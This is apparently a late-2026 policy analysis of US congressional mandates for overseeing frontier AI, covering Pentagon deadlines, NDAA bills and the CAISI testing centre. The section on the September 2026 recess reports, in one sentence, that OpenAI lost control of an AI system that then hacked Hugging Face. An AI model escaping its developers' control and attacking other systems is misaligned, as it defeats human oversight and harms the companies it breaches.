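Ten weeks after the first letter, Banks wrote again about the risks of advanced AI. *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight to address emerging national security* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) shows that he addressed this letter to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and State, the national cyber director and the White House science adviser, but not to Hegseth. He praised the recipients' handling of new security threats, including those raised by Anthropic's Mythos model. By then, most of the officials dealing with an actual advanced model seem to have worked outside the Pentagon, even though Congress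 had told the Pentagon to prepare for one.

### How the timetable compares with events

In April, the month the steering committee was due to start work, Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. The Pentagon's first required framework for assessing such models is due almost a year after that release.

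In the 5 June memorandum that ordered changes to the autonomous weapons directive, the president also told Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing processes within 120 days, by 3 October. The purpose was "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several suppliers. Congress had already ordered guidelines for evaluating models the Pentagon might buy, but the team writing them had been due to form only four days before the memorandum. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how the two efforts will fit together. If the Pentagon met the president's deadline, it changed how it buys frontier models about eight months before it has to finish its framework for assessing them.

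On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. In November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office. The department said that the office's mission had not changed and that existing programmes would continue, according to *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026). The office's duties under section 1533 come from statute, so the new name should not affect them.

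A slow timetable has some advantages. In 2020, Congress gave OMB 270 days to write government-wide guidance, and OMB took more than three years. A framework that says how to test any model for a given use could also outlast many releases, while one written in a hurry might fit only the models available at the time. Basumallik and colleagues accept that the team's task is difficult but think the long schedule could defeat its purpose. An interim version after six months would have eased the conflict between speed and durability, since the department could have applied it to new purchases while the team improved it.

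The order of the deadlines is harder to defend. The steering committee must report four months before the assessment framework is due, so its advice on governing advanced AI cannot draw on the finished framework. The committee, the most senior group responsible for advanced AI, then expires on 31 December 2027, one day before the deadline for assessing the major systems. It will not see the full results if the department uses all the time it has.

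### What the FY2027 bills would add

The House and Senate committees' drafts of the FY2027 NDAA include provisions on buying AI competitively, using AI agents "at scale and speed", adversaries' AI capabilities, autonomous weapons, and the reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department. This reporting could give Congress information that the FY2026 orders do not. A policy or framework describes how the Pentagon intends to manage AI, but a record of incidents would show where a system failed, provided that staff reported the failure and the information reached the committees.

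Representative Pat Harrigan wanted to go much further by rewriting section 238 itself. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), submitted in June for the House debate, would create a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Chief Digital and AI Officer. Such an amendment joins the bill only if the House Rules Committee allows a vote on it and the House approves it.

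The proposal would supply much of what the steering committee lacks. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields, including weapons science, hacking, persuasion and improving itself. The department would have to run war games on crises caused by such AI, plan its response, and identify any legal powers or staff it lacked. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. They would spend periods of at least 90 days at leading AI laboratories to keep their knowledge current.

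Harrigan's reporting rules are also stricter. The officer would have 180 days to propose a measurable benchmark for every duty in section 238. Regular reports would explain each benchmark the department missed and what it planned to do about it. Eight years after the original law passed, Harrigan also wanted the first report to assess how well the office had carried out section 238 since then and identify "specific deficiencies".

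The amendment's own weakness is how much it would require. An office that already leads the sandbox task force and the model assessment team would have to produce an initial report, a yearly progress report, a yearly report on recruitment, a yearly classified assessment of adversaries, and several one-off plans. The amendment authorises a new way of hiring experts but specifies no funding to pay them. One of the studies, on whether the Pentagon should run its own secure project to build artificial general intelligence, could alone occupy a small staff for a year.

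Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records committee votes of 44–12 in the House on 4 June and 18–9 in the Senate on 10 June. The House bill faced much more opposition on the floor, where members rejected the first set of debate rules 224–198 before narrowly passing the bill on 22 July. Opponents objected to its cost, the war with Iran and closer military cooperation with Israel, according to FOX 9's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). An effort to remove the Israel provisions was still under way on 12 November, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed only documents from the House stage, and no compromise text.

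The bill could still pass quickly. In 2025 negotiators released their compromise on 7 December, and President Trump signed it 11 days later. But any version that passes by the end of this Congress in early January will come too soon for Congress to draw on the steering committee's report. Its next chance to do so would be the FY2028 bill. If the House committee follows the same calendar as in 2026, it will publish its drafts in late May, nearly four months after the report is due and days before the deadline for the model assessment framework.

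## Do mandates build the capacity to oversee frontier AI, or replace it?

The FY2026 orders require the Pentagon to assess the AI it uses. Overseeing frontier AI also means dealing with the companies that build it, whoever their customers are. For that, a government needs five things: expert staff, money, access to models before and after release, legal power to demand information, and enough continuity to keep the other four when the president changes.

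### What each requirement involves

In spring 2026 the US government lacked some of the capacity it needed to oversee frontier AI. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to it. This account comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the government to spend more on testing AI, so the episode supports its case.

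Expert staff matter because test results are hard to interpret. A model's score depends partly on the software that testers build around it, so they have to try several set-ups to find out what the model can do. They may then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it failed because the task was too hard or the question was faulty. IFP puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. Nearly all of its budget for a government testing centre is for staff and overheads, and computing adds only 8 per cent to that cost.

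Testers need access before release to warn people in time, and after release because developers change their models and users find new ways to use them. Legal power matters when a company does not want to answer questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developer or a vendor it has chosen.

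A government with all five could still decide not to regulate anything, but without them it would struggle to tell whether it should. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Congress had enacted no law giving any agency broad authority over AI by June 2025. No law since then is known to have done so.

### The case that mandates build capacity

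A mandate can make busy officials pay attention. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee a high priority for the department. That interest is easier to sustain when the law sets a date and names an official to ask.

Mandates also create lasting offices. The Pentagon's AI office, whose duties go back to section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA, now has to assess the department's major AI systems. The AI Training Act of 2022 also required AI training for federal buyers and programme managers, which should help them ask vendors better questions.

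Finally, a mandate can give the drafters of a stronger law an existing statute to build on. Two bills now before Congress, one on AI testing and one on the National AI Research Resource, would amend the National AI Initiative Act, which consists largely of orders to plan, coordinate and report.

But most of this capacity concerns the government's own use of AI. Learning to buy software well does not teach an official to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The AI in Government Act places no duties on developers, and Congress set up the sandbox task force largely to speed up adoption. When the Stanford researchers searched for what the law required agencies to produce, they found that the results were often poor even in this narrower field.

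Supporters can answer that buying gives the government leverage, and that some of the FY2026 orders are meant to use it. This argument is good for models the government buys, but much weaker for models that a developer uses only internally or is willing to sell only to other customers.

Basumallik and colleagues cite the Nunn-Lugar programme as an example of how much an NDAA, the yearly defence bill, can achieve. The programme, which secured and dismantled weapons of the former Soviet Union, began as a proposed amendment to an NDAA. But Nunn-Lugar paid people to do that work, so while it shows what the bill can include, it is little evidence of what required reports can achieve.

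### The case that mandates replace action

In a footnote, Pray quotes Lee Hamilton, a long-serving member of the House, who described a reporting requirement as "an easy out or a face-saving measure" for a member without the votes to pass a bill. Hamilton led a 1988 review of the reports that Congress required on foreign aid. He concluded that some were valuable but that Congress could do without most of them. His task force found that many were too long for anyone to read.

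The best reply starts from his own description. If a member does not have the votes for a law, the report has not displaced one. Without the report, Congress might have done nothing, and a report at least records some facts.

That reply works for the day of the vote but less well for the years after it. A member who wins a study can tell voters that Congress is dealing with the problem, and may then stop trying to persuade colleagues. In most of the known AI cases, however, members kept working on the issue. Representatives Langevin and Stefanik, who had helped create the National Security Commission on AI, put its proposals into later bills. The armed services committees followed each report on autonomous weapons with a further demand and eventually drafted rules. But members who lost interest would have left fewer traces, so these examples may overstate how often members persist.

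There is little evidence for the second complaint, that a pending study gives Congress a reason to wait. Congress barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek without asking for a study first, and it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act when it had apparently received few of the deepfake reports it had ordered. It seems to legislate when it has the votes, whatever reports are outstanding, which also suggests that the reports do little to shape the laws.

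Presidents can also respond to questions by pointing to a study. When the Associated Press asked the White House about the government's AI testing centre in November 2026, the White House did not address the specific questions but mentioned that President Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The third complaint, that reports use up scarce experts, is harder to dismiss. Pray cites an estimate that by 1990 Congress was requiring about 3,000 reports a year at a cost of $350 million, or roughly $117,000 each at the prices of the time. For AI, the shortage of people matters more than the cost. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a batch of bills with at least five new jobs for NIST, as listed in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).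 NIST would have to:

- write guidelines on making federal data easier to use for training AI;
- run a pilot on how to document AI models;
- support standards for tracing the origin of digital content;
- start a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems;
- improve how people measure data centres' use of energy and water.

On the same day, the committee approved a bill that would limit how many top technical experts the testing centre could hire. Some of the five jobs would suit other NIST staff, tracking flaws is itself part of oversight, and a testing centre has to report its results. Still, Congress could defend new assignments much more easily if it also added staff to carry them out.

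### Six mandates scored on the five requirements

The scores below cover what each mandate supplied directly. A mandate would also deserve credit if its report led to a later law that gave an agency new powers, but no such law is known for frontier AI.

| Mandate | Expert staff | Money | Access to models | Power to demand information | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act | Partly: a job category and staff forecasts, all late | No: it orders plans, not spending | No: it covers agencies' own uses | No: it places no duties on developers | Partly: the guidance outlasted a president, but the AI centre's section lapsed |
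| Use-case inventories | No: no posts came with the duty | No: no funds came with it either | No: agencies list uses and hand over no models | Partly: it binds agencies, not companies | Partly: the duty runs for five years |
| National Security Commission on AI | Partly: a planned staff of 26, for about two and a half years | Partly: about $5 million a year while it lasted | No: it studied policy | No: it could only advise | No: it closed in October 2021 |
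| NIST's AI risk framework | Partly: NIST's specialists gained experience | Partly: the act authorised funds but did not provide them | No: it is guidance | No: no federal law makes companies follow it | Yes: NIST must update it, and it has outlasted a change of president |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | No: it has no staff of its own | No: it has no budget of its own | No: it forecasts and plans | No: it has no powers over developers | No: it ends in December 2027 |
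| Pentagon model assessment team | Partly: it must name specialist leads, with no known new posts | No: none known | Partly: models the Pentagon uses or may buy | Partly: it can ask as a customer | Partly: it lasts until the end of 2030 |

Many of these scores are debatable. The framework might deserve only "partly" for continuity, because the White House wants NIST to rewrite parts of its guidance. The commission could also get credit for the staff who later worked on AI elsewhere.

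The columns on access and legal power are less open to dispute. Only the Pentagon's assessment team has any claim to access, and that claim depends on a developer wanting to sell. The inventories bind only agencies. None of the six mandates lets an official require a company to hand over an unreleased model or explain how it tested one. Congress designed most of them for other purposes, so a low score does not mean that a mandate failed to do what Congress intended. But the low scores do count against the claim that the mandates together have prepared the government to oversee frontier AI.

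### CAISI, which Congress did not create

The civilian unit that comes closest to overseeing frontier models began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created within NIST by executive decision in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk recounts. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the main bills on the subject still call it CAISI.

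The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has obtained access to models before their public release, which no mandate has supplied. Anthropic and OpenAI signed research and testing agreements with it in August 2024, less than a year after its creation was announced, and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the government can test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. Testers can use these versions to see what a model is able to do in cases where the ordinary version might refuse.

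The agreements are voluntary, so a developer that declined to sign would break no law. The centre's mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, uses the word "voluntary" and limits the centre to leading unclassified evaluations.

CAISI can work quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. The testers judged it probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) at its release. It was close in overall ability to an American model from December 2025, and in hacking ability to one from February 2026. Legislators could use figures like these when deciding how tightly to control exports of AI chips.

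### How weak the centre's position is

CAISI's budget is small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal year 2026. IFP puts its working budget at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The Associated Press estimates that the centre's British counterpart has about eight times that appropriation.

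A current public figure for the centre's staff is hard to find. At IFP's price for a technical specialist, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent nothing on computers, contractors or anything else, so it probably has fewer specialists than that. IFP estimates that a bare version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos.

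Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the centre in about April. By October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to them. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings that displeased the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring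 the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The dispute over publication is an early test of the critics' fear. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, then wrote to the two officials about reports that it had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let its research appear where possible, since researchers and businesses had used its warnings about DeepSeek's security flaws (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST still released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, so either the halt came later than the first reports suggested or it made an exception for Chinese models. By November the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped.

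Some of the government's capacity may have moved into classified work. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. The agencies also decide which models count as "covered". The NSA has deep expertise in this field, as Budd acknowledged, and classified tests can use secret information that CAISI's tests cannot. But the administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders cannot tell how many people work on these tests, what the results were or whether any company has refused to take part.

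Of the five requirements, CAISI does well on access, partly meets the need for staff and money, and lacks both legal power and continuity. NIST's framework is almost the opposite. Congress required regular revisions of the framework, but a statute could have produced CAISI's agreements only if it also compelled or persuaded companies to sign them.

### What a statute would add to CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in statute, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it by memo. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Many of the centre's duties now come from the White House's AI Action Plan, which, as IFP notes, makes recommendations to agencies but does not bind them.

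The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, double the 2026 appropriation but less than the president requested and less than IFP's bare minimum. The appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year. Both parties on the committee voted for the bill but apparently wanted a bigger centre. Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. He did the same with an amendment to remove the limit on technical experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop.

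The bill would give the centre some continuity and perhaps money. But nothing in Roll Call's account of the bill suggests that developers would have to hand over their models, so the centre's access would still depend on the companies' goodwill.

A well-drafted mandate would help here. If the law required CAISI to send Congress its unclassified findings on each major model and to publish them, an order to stop publishing would conflict with a statute. Members would also know when a report was missing. Most AI mandates are weak because nobody with access to the models has to answer them, but this one would go to CAISI's staff, who have that access.

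### How study bills and stronger bills have fared

Bills that order a study or guidance and bills that grant powers or money have both had mixed fortunes since 2025.

| Bill | What it would do | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| DETECT Act of 2025 | Order a GAO report on using AI to catch tax fraud | Introduced, August 2025 |
| H.R. 3679 | Order NIST to write AI resources and review them every two years | Passed the House, February 2026 |
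| SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act | Require a yearly report on one agency's AI | Passed the House, 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make developers submit advanced models for federal testing | Introduced, September 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Put CAISI into law and create AI testbeds | Introduced, February 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put CAISI into law with $20 million a year | Approved by House committee, June 2026 |
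| Great American AI Act | Put CAISI into law, set rules for frontier AI and override state laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go furthest towards filling the two empty columns of the scoring table. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give the department the information it requests. A company that deployed a model without doing so would face fines of at least $1 million a day. No committee vote on the bill is known. The bill also contains a study mandate, which gives the department about a year to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. That study would rest on compulsory tests, a much better basis than a literature review.

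The CAISI bills have wide support but move slowly. A version of the Future of AI Innovation Act cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but its sponsors had to start again in the next Congress.

Larger legislative packages get drawn into the dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would give CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay experts above the usual federal limits, but it would also override state AI laws. One advocacy group called the override "a generational mistake", and some Republicans feared that the bill's regulations would hold back innovation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

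Two of the three study or guidance bills in the table have passed the House, and none of the four stronger bills has. This difference doesn't show much, because the table includes only a few of the dozens of AI bills in Congress, and most bills of every kind die in committee. The two that passed are also modest measures, and the third, which is the closest to a pure study bill, did not advance.

### The September 2026 recess

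Pressure to act peaked in late summer 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of an AI system, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a House committee to take up another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in September, with new language on containing such systems. Evidence of a committee vote that month is hard to find.

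On 14 September CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members passed AI safeguards. Two days later *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that more members were willing to regulate AI development but that the process might take time. By 18 September the House had left early for a recess lasting until after the November elections.

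Congress also left without ordering a study of the problem. The president filled some of the gap with a voluntary safety pact, asking AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. He also created a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). This is a single episode, but it fits the defence of mandates better than Hamilton's criticism, because Congress was left with neither a law nor a report of its own.

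Congress may demand more information from AI companies in 2027. In October 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. After the Democrats' gains in November, the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies to prepare for congressional inquiries early in the new Congress. Committees can already subpoena documents and witnesses, so inquiries would partly make up for the AI mandates' lack of power to demand information. But committees would still need staff who know which documents to ask for, and subpoenas are poorly suited to testing models.

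### What nobody can observe

Whether mandates replace stronger action depends on what Congress would have done without them, which nobody can observe. Comparing subjects that have mandated studies with subjects that don't would mislead, because members order studies mainly where they are uncertain or divided, and Congress would pass fewer laws on those subjects even if the studies had no effect.

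Drafting histories can partly get around the problem. If a committee replaced a licensing rule with a study, that would be good evidence of substitution, although the rule might have failed anyway. The AI Futures Steering Committee does not seem to have replaced a stronger proposal, because Senator Rounds's original bill already proposed a steering committee. The steering committee may still have satisfied members who would otherwise have asked for more, but the text would not show this.

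The steering committee's report will give better evidence than most because it is due on 31 January 2027, as a new Congress takes up frontier AI. If members who oppose a testing bill argue that Congress should wait for the report, or for the assessment framework due four months later, that will be the first clear example of delay in the record.
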